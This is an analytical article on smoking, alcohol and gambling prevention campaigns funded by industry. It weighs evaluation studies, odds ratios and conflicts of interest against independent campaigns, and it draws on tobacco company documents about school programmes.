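The odds ratio of 1.76 amounts to a small difference in the number of pupils, because few in any group came to intend to smoke soon. Suppose that 3 of every 100 pupils with low recall of the Philip Morris campaign did. Their odds would be 3 to 97, or about 0.031. Multiplying these by 1.76 gives odds of about 0.054, or roughly 5 pupils in 100. High recall would then go with about 2 more pupils in every 100 who intended to smoke soon.

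Truth's odds ratio of 0.75 for recent smoking looks less dramatic, but it describes a more common outcome. If 18 of every 100 pupils with low recall of truth took up smoking, about 14 of every 100 with high recall did. That is a difference of 4 in 100, and it concerns smoking rather than intentions. (The starting figures of 3 and 18 are assumptions that roughly fit the overall shares in the table.)

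Among pupils who had tried smoking or were open to it, high recall of the truth campaign was associated with an odds ratio of 2.57 for thinking that smoking a pack a day puts people at moderate or great risk. Davis and colleagues describe the pupils with high recall as 2.6 times more likely to think so, which confuses odds with probability. Since 73% of the whole group thought so by the end, the odds ratio is consistent with a rise from about 64% to about 82%, which is still large.

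Among pupils who had never tried smoking and were not open to it, those with high recall of the Philip Morris campaign were more likely to disapprove of people their age smoking, to believe that one in three people who start smoking young will die of it, and to see not smoking as a way to express independence. The odds ratios were about 1.4 in each case. Among pupils who had tried smoking or were open to it, high recall was not associated with a difference in any of the seven beliefs. The campaign seems to have reinforced the views of teenagers who were already unlikely to smoke.

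Teenagers' direct reactions to the advertisements fit that pattern. In *Comparing adolescent reactions to national tobacco countermarketing advertisements using Web TV* (2005), Niederdeppe, Hersey and colleagues showed more than 900 respondents advertisements from both campaigns in random order. Those least likely to smoke rated Philip Morris's "My Reasons" favourably, but older teenagers at higher risk liked it much less. Truth's "Body Bags" and "Daily Dose" did better across all risk groups. However, "Shredder", a truth advertisement that attacked the industry, got lower ratings from teenagers who had not seen it before.

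### Advertisements aimed at parents

Tobacco companies also paid for advertisements that addressed parents. In *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising*, Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006) used commercial ratings data, rather than viewers' recall, to work out how many of the companies' advertisements of each kind the average teenager had seen in each of 75 American media markets (areas served by the same set of television stations). They matched these averages to surveys of 103,172 school pupils conducted between 1999 and 2002.

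Advertisements aimed at teenagers bore little relation to what teenagers believed, intended or did. The parent-targeted ones had worse results among older pupils, those in grades 10 and 12, who are mostly 15 to 18. Each additional viewing in the four months before the survey went with:

- lower perceived harm from smoking (odds ratio 0.93, range 0.88–0.98);
- stronger approval of smoking (1.11, 1.03–1.20);
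- stronger intentions to smoke in future (1.12, 1.04–1.21);
- higher odds of having smoked in the past 30 days (1.12, 1.04–1.19).

An odds ratio of 1.12 is small, but it applies to each viewing. If 20 of every 100 older pupils smoked in a market, one more viewing per pupil would go with about 22 of every 100 smoking. That would be a large effect for a single advertisement aimed at parents, so it seems more likely that part of the link reflects other differences between places. The researchers adjusted for many of these, including cigarette prices, smoke-free laws and other anti-smoking advertising on television, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. They could not adjust for unmeasured differences, and companies may have bought more airtime where they thought they had a problem with young smokers. The researchers concluded only that the parent-targeted advertisements "may have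 harmful effects".

David Sutton, a Philip Morris spokesman, refused to comment on the study's validity and said the company's current advertisements were directed at parents. According to HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*, he justified this by citing experts who consider parents the greatest single influence on whether children smoke. Those experts may well be right, but that doesn't show that a cigarette company's advertisements change what parents do.

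### Testing the evidence

#### Memory as a measure of exposure

Apart from Wakefield and colleagues, the researchers mostly relied on what teenagers remembered seeing. *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Mass Media in Discouraging Smoking Behavior*, a chapter in a National Cancer Institute review, explains how this can mislead. A campaign that does nothing will seem to prevent smoking if non-smokers pay more attention to its advertisements, and will seem to cause smoking if teenagers who are tempted to smoke notice them more. The chapter cites surveys of 14- and 15-year-olds in 21 communities, in which more frequent exposure to anti-tobacco advertising was associated with more smoking. The reviewers suspected that selective memory was the reason.

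This bias could affect both halves of the comparison, but it does not easily explain the results. Teenagers who were already determined not to smoke liked the Philip Morris advertisements best. If they also remembered those advertisements best, the campaign should have looked more effective than it was, but its results were neutral or poor. If teenagers tempted to smoke noticed all anti-smoking advertisements more, the truth campaign should have looked harmful too. In the survey of schools, 31.2% of pupils at high risk of smoking and 30.5% of those at low risk had high recall of truth.

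#### How weak the case for harm is

Only one of the seven results for "Think. Don't Smoke" in the table is statistically significant. The campaign was not significantly associated with taking up smoking. Researchers also look for a dose-response relationship, in which more exposure goes with a larger effect, because chance and background differences are less likely to produce one. The odds ratio for intending to smoke soon was 1.47 with medium recall of the Philip Morris campaign and 1.76 with high recall, but the difference between the two was not significant.

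The high-recall group was also small, with only about 750 of the pupils in that analysis, so the estimate of 1.76 probably depends on around 40 teenagers. However, all seven of the campaign's odds ratios for high recall are above 1, and none suggests a benefit. Because the seven questions overlap, this is weaker evidence than seven separate results would be, but a campaign that worked should have produced at least some odds ratios below 1.

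These studies also lack a baseline for "Think. Don't Smoke." It had been on air for more than a year when Legacy ran its first telephone survey, and none of the studies had measured the same teenagers' beliefs before the campaign started. The survey does provide a baseline for truth, which began later.

#### The experiment that found nothing

Davis and colleagues ended up relying on respondents' memory, but their school survey was meant for an experiment. Researchers matched communities and randomly chose which would receive more truth advertising. In two communities, Legacy's advertising rose to between 100% and 120% of the national average, while most of the others had little. The experiment would have provided the best evidence on the truth campaign, because chance would have decided who saw more of it.

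The extra advertising barely changed how many pupils said they knew the campaign, and smoking, intentions and beliefs did not differ significantly between the communities. The researchers then turned to differences in individual recall, so the figure of 0.75 came from a second-choice method, used after the better one had found no significant differences. The experiment could still have missed an effect of the truth campaign, because it covered only seven communities and the difference in awareness was modest.

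The case for truth is stronger because other studies used measures that don't depend on what teenagers remembered. *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking* (2005), by many of the same researchers, compared smoking trends among about 50,000 pupils a year in places that received more or less truth advertising. It attributed part of the decline in youth smoking to the campaign. A later cohort study used the same kind of measure and estimated that truth may have prevented as many as 450,000 young people from starting between 2000 and 2004, according to a systematic review, *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*. This is an upper figure from a statistical model, and places that saw more truth advertising may have differed in other ways.

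Independent campaigns have also had results elsewhere. From 1967 to 1971, American broadcasters had to air one free anti-smoking advertisement for every three cigarette commercials. A study of 6,768 adolescents, described in a National Cancer Institute review, found that smoking was 3.0 to 3.4 percentage points lower in that period than in the 16 months before. In Massachusetts, researchers asked young people which of the state's anti-smoking advertisements they remembered and followed up four years later. Those aged 12 and 13 at the start who remembered any had about half the odds of becoming smokers compared with those who remembered none. There was no significant effect among those aged 14 and 15.

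#### Who did the evaluating

Most studies that compare the two campaigns came from Legacy's side. Two of the 2002 article's six authors were Cheryl Healton, Legacy's chief executive, and Lyndon Haviland, its chief operating officer. The school survey had four authors, one from Legacy and two from RTI International, the research institute that coordinated Legacy's evaluations. Truth's budget had fallen by more than half since its peak in 2001, and the 2009 article ends by arguing that effective prevention campaigns should remain a public health priority. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but Legacy had a reason to want favorable results, just as Philip Morris had a reason to test only whether its advertisements were clear.

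Wakefield and colleagues, university researchers and others who worked for neither campaign, also found no benefit from the industry's youth advertisements, so that result does not depend on Legacy.

In *Industry sponsored anti-smoking ads and adolescent reactance*, Henriksen, Dauphinee and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 832 pupils aged 14 to 17 at a large Californian high school to watch five smoking prevention advertisements from Philip Morris or Lorillard, five from Legacy, or five advertisements about drunk driving. The groups did not differ in their intention to smoke when questioned immediately afterwards, so the industry's advertisements did not backfire, but Legacy's did not help either. However, the pupils who had watched the industry's advertisements had a better opinion of tobacco companies.

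The pupils saw the ads only once, at school, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of years of exposure on television. They were also a convenience sample from one school. But they were randomly assigned to the ads they saw, so selective memory can't explain the results. The experiment supports the survey finding that industry advertising made teenagers think better of the industry, but not the finding that it made them want to smoke.

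### A government campaign that failed too

If industry control were the main reason for such failures, campaigns without it should usually do better. The largest American test is the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy ran to discourage young people from using drugs, especially marijuana. Congress appropriated more than $1.2 billion for it between 1998 and 2004, and no company that sold the drugs took part.

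*Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) reports the main results of the campaign's official evaluation. Interviewers visited nationally representative samples of young people at home in four rounds between September 1999 and June 2004. The sample shrank from 8,117 to 5,126, but in each later round the interviewers reached 86% to 93% of those still eligible, a much higher share than in the school survey of the truth campaign, which lost more than half of its pupils. The evaluators compared young people who had similar chances of seeing the advertising but had seen different amounts of it.

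In *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged the evaluation credible. The advertisements had not kept young people from starting marijuana or helped users to cut down. Among young people who did not use drugs, those who saw more of the advertisements tended to have weaker anti-drug norms and a stronger belief that other young people used marijuana. In some periods and subgroups, they were also slightly more likely to start using it. The drug policy office disagreed with the findings, but the auditors stood by them and advised Congress to consider limiting the campaign's budget until the office had credible evidence of an approach that worked.

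Young people remembered the anti-drug campaign's advertisements and had good impressions of them. In Legacy's surveys, between 70% and 80% of young people said that Philip Morris's advertisements would probably or definitely make a friend decide not to smoke. Legacy also reported that nearly 90% of those who could describe one of its own truth advertisements found it convincing. All three sponsors could therefore show that young people approved of their advertisements, whatever happened to drug use or smoking afterwards.

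The audit also shows why a favorable trend is not enough to establish that a campaign worked. Marijuana use among young people fell between 2002 and 2004, while the campaign was on air, and a sponsor could easily have claimed credit. The auditors did not accept the decline as evidence of success, because young people who had seen more of the advertisements were no less likely to use marijuana.

The evaluation had no measurements from before the campaign and, like the truth studies, depended on young people's memory of the advertisements. Michael Slater and colleagues, whom Drug Policy Facts quotes, point out these weaknesses when comparing it with their own study of a later version of the campaign, "Above the Influence". The later advertisements linked not using marijuana with independence and personal ambitions. Young people who had seen more of them were less likely to take up marijuana,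 and Slater and colleagues found no sign of the earlier harm.

The government paid for both versions, but the second version's message was closer to truth's approach of appealing to teenagers' wish for independence. The comparison is loose, since the two campaigns ran at different times and separate teams evaluated them. But it suggests that a campaign with no commercial funder can fail because of a poor message, and that replacing the message can help even if the funder stays the same.

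### How much the funder explains

The best-supported finding is that the tobacco companies' youth advertisements did not reduce teenage smoking in any measurable way. Researchers with and without ties to Legacy found this using people's memory of the advertisements, ratings data and a classroom experiment. The evidence that the advertisements caused smoking is much weaker. For the youth campaign, it comes mainly from measures of intention to smoke, and for the parent-targeted advertisements, from one observational study of older pupils. Healton had grounds for telling Philip Morris that its campaign did not work, but weaker grounds for suggesting that it did harm.

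The finding that the companies' image improves also holds up, and it is harder to attribute to a poor message. The Californian pupils thought better of tobacco companies after watching ten minutes or less of advertisements, even though the advertisements had not changed their intention to smoke. Unlike a government, a cigarette company has a product that such goodwill can protect, so it can benefit from a prevention campaign even if the campaign doesn't reduce smoking.

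It is harder to tell whether the funder caused the failure, because nobody ran the same advertisements under both Philip Morris's name and Legacy's. The anti-drug campaign shows that a message can be dull or counterproductive without industry funding. But a government office can drop a message that fails and try one that attacks the sellers. Truth's message was that cigarette companies target teenagers and hide the harm, and Philip Morris could hardly have paid to broadcast that about itself. If the funder matters, it is probably because it limits which messages a campaign can try.

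## Campaigns paid for by alcohol and gambling companies

Alcohol and gambling companies have also paid for a great deal of education about their own products, from school plays to slogans on football shirts. Researchers have rarely been able to compare it with an independent campaign, as they did with the "truth" and "Think. Don't Smoke" campaigns. They have mostly studied the content of the lessons and websites, or asked people what the slogans mean. For gambling, they have also given people real money to test whether a warning makes them bet less.

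Critics accuse these campaigns of misleading people, having no effect and making things worse, often without distinguishing between the three claims. A close reading can show that a leaflet misleads, but only a comparison with people who didn't see it can show that it failed or did harm. Accuracy doesn't guarantee that a leaflet will work, and a slanted lesson can still put some teenagers off drinking.

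### Alcohol lessons in schools

*Distilling the curriculum* (van Schalkwyk, Petticrew and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest study of lessons about alcohol. The team collected the materials for three programmes from teachers and websites between 2017 and 2019. Two researchers read everything separately, then agreed on how to classify it.

Diageo, the maker of Guinness and Smirnoff, has sponsored Smashed, a touring play with lesson plans, since 2005. Talk About Alcohol is a manual and website from the Alcohol Education Trust, a charity. Drinkaware for Education comes from Drinkaware, a charity that alcohol companies fund.

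| Programme | Industry money | Reach | What the materials had on cancer | What they had on alcohol marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smashed | Diageo's sponsorship | 90 UK schools on the 2018 tour; more than 20 countries in all | Nothing in the UK version; mouth and throat cancer in New Zealand's | Nothing |
| Talk About Alcohol | 21% to 40% of the charity's yearly income from corporate partnerships, 2017–2020 | About 700,000 children, by the charity's estimate | Breast cancer in the manual, as a result of excess; only liver cancer on the website's map of the body | One optional task to do at home with parents |
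| Drinkaware for Education | An industry-funded charity | No published figure | Nothing in the primary lesson on harms; "getting cancer" in the secondary one | Nothing |

All three programmes attributed underage drinking mainly to peer pressure and poor choices. A Smashed lesson asked pupils to rank influences such as the weather, the news, an argument, friends and Facebook. Alcohol advertising wasn't among the examples, and none of the programmes covered the price of alcohol or how easy it is to buy.

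They treated drinking as a normal adult pleasure that children should learn to manage. One Talk About Alcohol game had younger children name five brands. Another exercise used a picture of a seesaw to show that zero to two drinks was the right balance. A worksheet asked pupils aged 14 to 16 to weigh alcohol's good and bad effects on their community. It listed alcoholism and fights as bad effects, and jobs, lively city centres, the drinks industry and bottle makers as good ones. A slide in Drinkaware's secondary lesson showed the words "Drinking alcohol makes you happy" beside smiling young adults at a meal, although the teacher's notes added that too much alcohol increases anxiety and stress.

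The lessons' coverage of cancer is easier to check than their tone. The risk of breast and bowel cancer rises steadily with the amount people drink, so a lesson that links the risk only to heavy drinking is wrong. Talk About Alcohol's online body map showed only a man and left out breast cancer. One Drinkaware sheet for secondary pupils included a question about how alcohol affects bowel, stomach and breast cancers, but referred them to the charity's main website for the answer.

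It is less clear how much of this the funders caused. The researchers knew who had paid for each programme and did not analyse independent lessons for comparison. Some independent programmes also concentrate on the individual. Life Skills Training, a drug-prevention course that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has recommended, covers decision-making, self-esteem and peer pressure, and has a single unit on advertising. Unplugged, another independent course, teaches pupils that alcohol is a drug, discusses its sale in supermarkets and says that peers can be a good influence. An emphasis on peer pressure is therefore weak evidence of industry influence. The omission of cancers is better evidence, though a careless independent author could have left them out too.

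One change to the Talk About Alcohol manual looks more suspicious. An earlier edition briefly mentioned marketing tactics such as alcopops and the exploitation of Christmas, but the 2018 edition did not. Nobody outside the charity knows why. Some of the charity's industry money had come through a blind trust, which is meant to keep donors at a distance from the recipient.

van Schalkwyk and colleagues found no robust, independent evidence that the programmes reduced drinking among young people, but they did not measure the lessons' effects themselves. They still recommended that schools stop using such materials. That recommendation rests on the omissions and the conflict of interest, and doesn't depend on any pupil having drunk more as a result.

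### The dispute over cancer

In 2018 Mark Petticrew and colleagues published a study of how 27 alcohol industry bodies around the world described the link between drinking and cancer. *Reply to Comment on Maani Hessari*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, summarises the three tactics they found: denying or omitting the risk, mentioning cancer but misrepresenting the risk, and drawing attention away from alcohol's own effect on common cancers. According to *Bibliometric Analysis of Corporate Social Responsibility and Its Impact on Community Health*, the organisations played down breast and bowel cancer in particular and gave more emphasis to rarer types.

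Drinkaware, one of the 27, rejected the finding. Larsen, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware’s website*, argued that the analysis had ignored other information on the site and how the site ordered and emphasised its information. Larsen worked for Drinkaware. Petticrew's team replied with more examples of what it considered misleading, and later complained that Drinkaware's side was treating a peer-reviewed study as mere assertion and its own letter as evidence.

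Educ'Alcool, an industry-funded body in Quebec, made a similar objection to a study of what such organisations tell people about heart disease. Its representative described its information as unbiased and similar to that of bodies without industry funding, citing a table of risks as evidence. In *Educ' Alcool's misinformation*, Petticrew, van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2022) replied that the table came from a PDF report, whereas they had studied the web pages where the public would look.

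Both disputes are about whether it is enough for an organisation to publish a fact somewhere most people will not read it. An adult worried about cancer may well click through to a second page, but a ten-year-old in a classroom gets only the lesson, so it is harder to defend omissions from school materials by saying the facts are published elsewhere.

The content analyses are also not fully independent of one another. Petticrew or van Schalkwyk, both of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, worked on each of them and on the main study of gambling slogans. Both openly favour public health measures such as limits on marketing. Readers can easily check their quotations, but a team with other views might have weighed the same lessons differently.

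### What people make of "drink properly"

The alcohol industry set up and funded DrinkWise, an Australian organisation, in 2005 and has representatives on its board. In DrinkWise's 2014 campaign "How to Drink Properly", a suave, James Bond-style cartoon character told young adults not to drink "like an amateur". DrinkWise said it was speaking to them in their own language, but public health experts complained that the campaign made drinking look stylish.

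In *Should I drink responsibly, safely or properly?*, Jones, Hall and Kypri (2017) asked 180 people in shopping districts in Melbourne and Newcastle, New South Wales, what six slogans meant. For "Know when to say when", from the New South Wales government, 108 people said it meant knowing your limits and stopping there. No more than 6% gave any other single interpretation. For "Drinking: Do it properly", a third said it meant drinking in moderation, and the other answers varied widely. Fifteen people (8%) thought it encouraged them to drink more.

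The researchers then showed people a still from the DrinkWise advertisement and asked what "properly" meant, letting them choose several answers from a list. About half (52%) thought it meant being aware of one's limits, and 39% thought it meant being able to hold one's drink. But 24% chose looking cool, 21% picking the right sort of alcohol and 14% being able to mix a drink. Only 16% thought it meant staying sober.

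Some people may have thought of "looking cool" only because it was on the list. In the second part of the study, 480 Australians watched whole advertisements online and described the main message in their own words. The gap between the two campaigns was narrower this time. About 52% thought the government's advertisement was about knowing when to stop, and 46% thought the same of DrinkWise's. Another 30% took DrinkWise's message to be moderation. Only 16 people thought DrinkWise's advertisement encouraged more drinking, and 19 thought it was about being sophisticated.

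Jones and colleagues concluded that people clearly understood the government campaign, while many found the industry's ambiguous. That is fair for the slogans, but most viewers of the full DrinkWise advertisement understood it as advice to limit their drinking. Of the four advertisements viewers saw, DrinkWise's "How to Drink Properly" had the lowest share who thought it would change their behaviour, at 23%. The highest share, 40%, was for another DrinkWise advertisement, "Kids absorb your drinking", in which a boy fetches his father a beer.

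People's expectations of their own behaviour are a poor guide to what they do, as the tobacco and anti-drug campaigns showed. A 2020 Australian experiment by Brennan and colleagues came a little closer to measuring behaviour. It compared alcohol advertisements by public health agencies with advertisements by industry-funded bodies. *When the Fun Stops, Stop* (van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues, 2021) reports that the industry's advertisements were less effective at making people want and intend to drink less, and left them with a more favourable, fun-related image of drinkers. This resembles the classroom experiment in which teenagers thought better of tobacco companies after watching the companies' advertisements. But the Australian experiment measured intentions rather than drinking, and the two sets of advertisements differed in content as well as sponsor. For alcohol, there is much stronger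 evidence that the campaigns' content is misleading than that the campaigns increase or reduce drinking.

### Four bookmakers and a slogan

One gambling slogan provides better evidence on behaviour. In 2014 William Hill, Ladbrokes, Coral and Paddy Power, then the largest gambling companies in the UK, set up the Senet Group in response to public concern about gambling and its advertising. The group called itself independent. Outsiders held three of its five board seats, including the chair, but the industry provided all the money.

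Senet's main work was the campaign "When the Fun Stops, Stop", created by an advertising agency whose clients included gambling companies. By 2018, according to Senet, about 40% of British gambling companies were displaying the slogan. It also appeared on footballers' sleeves. In the original design, the word "FUN" was larger than either "STOP". Senet adjusted the sizes in June 2015 to bring them "into better balance", but "FUN" remained the largest word.

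Senet's chief executive defended this wording by saying that research among gamblers had shown that people on the way to addiction stopped enjoying themselves, so the loss of fun was an early warning. When critics objected to the word "fun", the chair replied that lecturing people can have the opposite effect. Researchers at the University of Bristol also advise that safer gambling messages should be relatable and not make people feel ashamed, but they conclude that the existing messages do not change gamblers' behaviour.

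van Schalkwyk and colleagues examined Senet's websites, advertisements, interviews and submissions to government. They found that the group described harm as the problem of a small, vulnerable minority and preferred voluntary measures to regulation. They found nothing in the campaign about depression, suicide, homelessness or domestic violence, and nothing to tell gamblers that some products are riskier than others.

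Senet also claimed that its campaign had helped more than a third of regular gamblers control their gambling, and told the government that millions of players had changed their behaviour. These claims came from online surveys of about 2,000 adults each, which a market research company ran for Senet between 2015 and 2017. The company asked people whether they recognised the slogan and whether it had prompted them to gamble more responsibly. The surveys had no comparison group and no record of anyone's betting.

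In 2018 the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates British advertising, rejected the Senet Group's published claim that the campaign reduced harm. Neil McArthur, who headed the industry's regulator, the Gambling Commission, said that claims by the marketing team behind a campaign didn't carry much weight. Senet closed in April 2020 and passed the slogan to the industry's trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council.

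### Betting with the slogan on the screen

Between May 2019 and October 2020, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2022) ran the test that Senet had not, reported in *Impact of the “when the fun stops, stop” gambling message*. They recruited about 3,000 British adults online who had gambled before and gave them money to bet with. Anyone who chose not to bet kept the money. The researchers randomly chose who saw the slogan while betting. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

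| Task | People who saw the slogan | People who did not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on real football matches | 254 | 252 | 41.3% of available bets made with the slogan, 37.8% without; odds ratio 1.22 (0.93–1.61) |
| Online roulette | 501 (yellow version), 500 (black and white) | 499 | Yellow version: 3.64% more of the available money bet (0.00–7.27%); black and white: no credible difference |
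| Bets on real football matches, second experiment | 502 | 501 | No credible difference; the largest was a 5.87% higher probability of betting everything (−1.44% to 13.20%) |

In the first football experiment, people who saw the slogan made slightly more bets, but the difference was not statistically significant. (The two percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 1.16. The published 1.22 probably comes from a model that allows for each person deciding on several bets.) Even at the lower end of the range, an odds ratio of 0.93, the slogan would have cut betting only from 37.8% of available bets to about 36%, which is a small benefit.

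The other two experiments used 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value under the researchers' model. People appeared to bet more because of the message only with the yellow slogan on the roulette game, and the interval for that effect starts at exactly zero. This was also one of several comparisons, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to stand out by chance.

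In slides on the early results, Newall (2020) stressed that the strongest effect in each of the three experiments pointed towards more betting. That is suggestive, but if the slogan did nothing, all three would point that way about one time in eight. The published article reports no evidence that the slogan protects gamblers, but does not conclude that it harms them.

The experiments tested the slogan at the moment of betting, with modest sums that the researchers had provided, and could not measure the effect of years of exposure. Most people in the comparison groups had probably seen the slogan many times already, since Senet itself reported that more than 80% of players knew its messages. If that earlier exposure had already changed how they bet, seeing the slogan again would have little further effect. But gambling companies put the slogan on betting advertisements and in shop windows,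 presumably so that people would see it when they were about to bet, and the experiments found no useful effect at that point.

The industry's next slogan, "Take time to think", did no better. Newall, Hayes and colleagues tested it on an online roulette game in *Evaluation of the “take time to think” safer gambling message*. According to Medical Xpress (2023), 1,500 people received £5 each to keep or gamble, and they showed no benefit from the message.

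The University of Warwick, the British Academy with the Leverhulme Trust, and the Swiss National Science Foundation funded the 2022 slogan experiments. None of them has an obvious stake in the result, so the finding of no benefit is more secure than the equivalent finding for tobacco, where much of the evidence came from the organisation that ran the rival campaign. However, the experiments didn't test an independently written message, so they can't show that one would have worked better.

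### A video about the advertisers

An independent video has since had better results, on different measures. Torrance, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of a brief intervention video on gambling advertising resistance*, randomly assigned 1,200 British gamblers aged 18 to 29 to watch a seven-minute film about gambling advertising or one of the same length about healthy eating. Academics and people harmed by gambling helped to develop the first film. Like the truth campaign, it warns young people about the seller, explaining five tactics that include "free" bets, sports sponsorship, and paid tipsters who earn a share of what their followers lose.

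The researchers measured scepticism about gambling advertising on a scale from 9 to 45. Straight after the film, viewers averaged 40.3 and the other group 34.7. A month later the figures were 38.3 and 34.7. The film's effect on confidence in recognising the advertisers' tactics, measured on a scale from 5 to 25, faded faster, with the gap between the groups shrinking from about 4.1 points to 1.4. The film also raised confidence less among people whose gambling already put them at high risk.

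Viewers also reported using fewer promotional offers in the month after the film. Of the film group members who had been using offers, 21% had stopped. Some would probably have stopped anyway, so comparing the two groups is a better guide to the film's effect. Average use, on a five-point scale from never to always, was 0.48 in the film group and 0.87 in the other, a difference the researchers classed as small.

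The researchers also list weaknesses. The participants were paid to watch, so nobody knows how many gamblers would choose to watch seven minutes of the film. Many could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, which could have biased the results because they were self-reported. The team did not check betting accounts or compare the film with other campaigns. The film changed the habits people reported, which is an easier test than the one the slogan failed, which measured real bets. The researchers' earlier funding came from both sides of the gambling debate. Torrance had received doctoral funding from GambleAware, an industry-funded charity. Newall, a co-author of both the film and slogan studies, had contributed to research funded by Clean Up Gambling, which campaigns for tighter regulation.

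The British government promised to replace the industry's slogans with independently written messages by mid-2024, and later moved the date to 2026.

### Shame as a side effect

Some researchers suspect that telling people to gamble responsibly hurts those who can't. *The impact of responsible gambling framing on people with lived experience* (Marko, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 15 Australians harmed by their own gambling and six harmed by a relative's. Many of the gamblers blamed themselves and felt ashamed of losing control, and some had hidden their gambling for fear of judgement. Several people found the messages hypocritical when they came from gambling companies. *Affected others’ perspectives on the burden, drivers, and prevention of gambling-related harms* (Ray, Grimani and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups in north-east England, in which 20 adults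 and teenagers thought the industry's slogans were ineffective.

The slogans could plausibly harm gamblers by making them feel ashamed, and a betting experiment would miss this. But interviews with people who have already suffered can't show how much of their shame came from the slogans, since families and society blame gamblers too. Marko and colleagues point out that public bodies have used similar taglines, such as "Embrace moderation" in Alberta and "You've got the power" in Australia. The second closely resembles "I've got the power", a school programme that Philip Morris sponsored in the 1990s.

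### Messages that stop a few people

The most favourable evidence comes from messages inside the game. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* covers 1.6 million sessions by about 70,000 players on a real gambling site. After a simple pop-up message, 0.67% of heavily involved players stopped at once. After a better-worded message that also compared their play with other people's and corrected common false beliefs, 1.39% did. The rate doubled, but the difference is about seven players in every thousand. The two groups saw the messages at different times and were not randomly assigned. The researchers think the messages caused players to stop, because players left in a burst at the moment the pop-up appeared.

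Independent programmes do not have a strong record. Clune, Ratnaike and colleagues (2024) reviewed 166 articles for an Australian public body in *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* and found little evidence that any programme reduces gambling harm across a whole population. Only eight articles reported randomised trials. According to *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting*, gamblers largely ignore generic slogans on signs, and messages can backfire when they reach the wrong audience.

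In one of the reviews that Clune and colleagues cover, Blank and colleagues identified on-screen pop-ups as the most promising way to get people to limit their own gambling, particularly strong warnings endorsed by a medical or government body. They found that school lessons improved knowledge and attitudes in the short term, but found little evidence of lasting effects. Gambling companies already set aside 20% of their digital and broadcast advertising budgets for safer gambling messages, according to GambleAware. Effective pop-ups need the companies' cooperation as well as their money, because the companies control the screen.

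## How a funder's interest changes a campaign

The tobacco, alcohol and gambling campaigns rarely mentioned what the companies themselves did. Research on these and other industries suggests seven ways a funder's interest could cause this omission. The evidence is best for tobacco because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release internal papers, which show what executives told one another about their prevention programmes. For other industries, researchers usually have only the finished campaign materials and must guess how they came about.

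Two studies of tobacco companies' internal documents matter most. For the first, Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz analysed nearly 500 documents, according to UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002). The second, *Avoiding “Truth”* (Mandel, Bialous and Glantz, 2006), traces how two companies promoted one school programme. Philip Morris had destroyed some emails about youth smoking prevention, and Mandel and colleagues interviewed nobody. Glantz, who worked on both studies, is an outspoken opponent of the industry, but the most damaging passages are in the companies' own words.

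### Paying for the messages that suit the company

A company can influence what pupils hear without rewriting a lesson, by passing over existing programmes that blame it and paying to spread one that doesn't. If that programme fails, the company has less reason than a health agency to drop it, because it may judge success by something other than the effect on pupils.

Landman and colleagues found no evidence that the tobacco industry's youth programmes had ever discussed nicotine addiction or the other dangers of smoking. They also found no company study of whether the programmes reduced smoking, though in the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, asked its lobbyists to rate the programmes' value as a legislative tool.

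Life Skills Training is the most revealing case because the companies didn't write it. Gilbert Botvin of Cornell University developed the course with public research money, and in 1997 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) named it one of two school programmes that reduced teenage tobacco use. The other, Project Towards No Tobacco Use, dealt only with tobacco and cost $16 per pupil a year. Life Skills Training cost $42, and only three of its 12 units were mainly about tobacco. Its advertising unit covered cigarettes and alcohol but left out the tobacco industry's history of marketing to young people.

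In 1998, after a proposed settlement that would have shielded them from future lawsuits collapsed, the main American cigarette companies set up a task force on youth smoking. Its members all agreed that cigarette advertising did not significantly influence children, a view that most public health experts rejected. By July the task force had concluded that Life Skills Training met and exceeded "all of our objectives".

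A Philip Morris planning document from 1999 explains the attraction. The company had low credibility and wanted to move prevention away from what it called the "medical model", meaning campaigns that exposed the industry's behaviour, and towards "positive youth development", in which people might see the company as a partner. Philip Morris and Brown & Williamson, the American arm of British American Tobacco, hired the public relations firm APCO to get the course into schools. By its own count, Philip Morris gave schools in 23 states more than $26 million for the course between 1999 and 2004.

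Corky Newton, a Brown & Williamson vice-president, urged colleagues abroad to sponsor similar programmes. In May 2000 she wrote that companies did not have to agree with everything in a programme, as long as they thought it likely to work. She added that the research on why children smoke "does not indict advertising as a cause of such behaviors".

The two companies also paid a firm called Interactive to evaluate the course. After a year, pupils knew more about the physical effects of smoking, but their decision-making skills had declined and more of them smoked. After two years, 12% of the national sample had smoked in the past 30 days, as had 11% of pupils in West Virginia, which had adopted the course statewide.

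These figures don't prove that the course failed, because teenagers smoke more as they get older, with or without lessons, and the rise matched the national trend. Interactive had a control group of 547 pupils but did not report how they compared with pupils who took the course. In October 2001 a Philip Morris manager called the lack of control groups "the most important methodological issue" in the evaluation. Two months later APCO announced that the companies would offer matching grants for a fourth year.

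The planning document makes it hard to believe that the companies chose the course for innocent reasons. Without it, their choice could be explained. Any funder might choose a course the CDC recommended, and Philip Morris planned to cite the recommendation in public. The recommendation doesn't explain why the companies passed over the other course on the same short list, which was cheaper and focused on their product, but a sincere funder might have preferred a course that covered several drugs.

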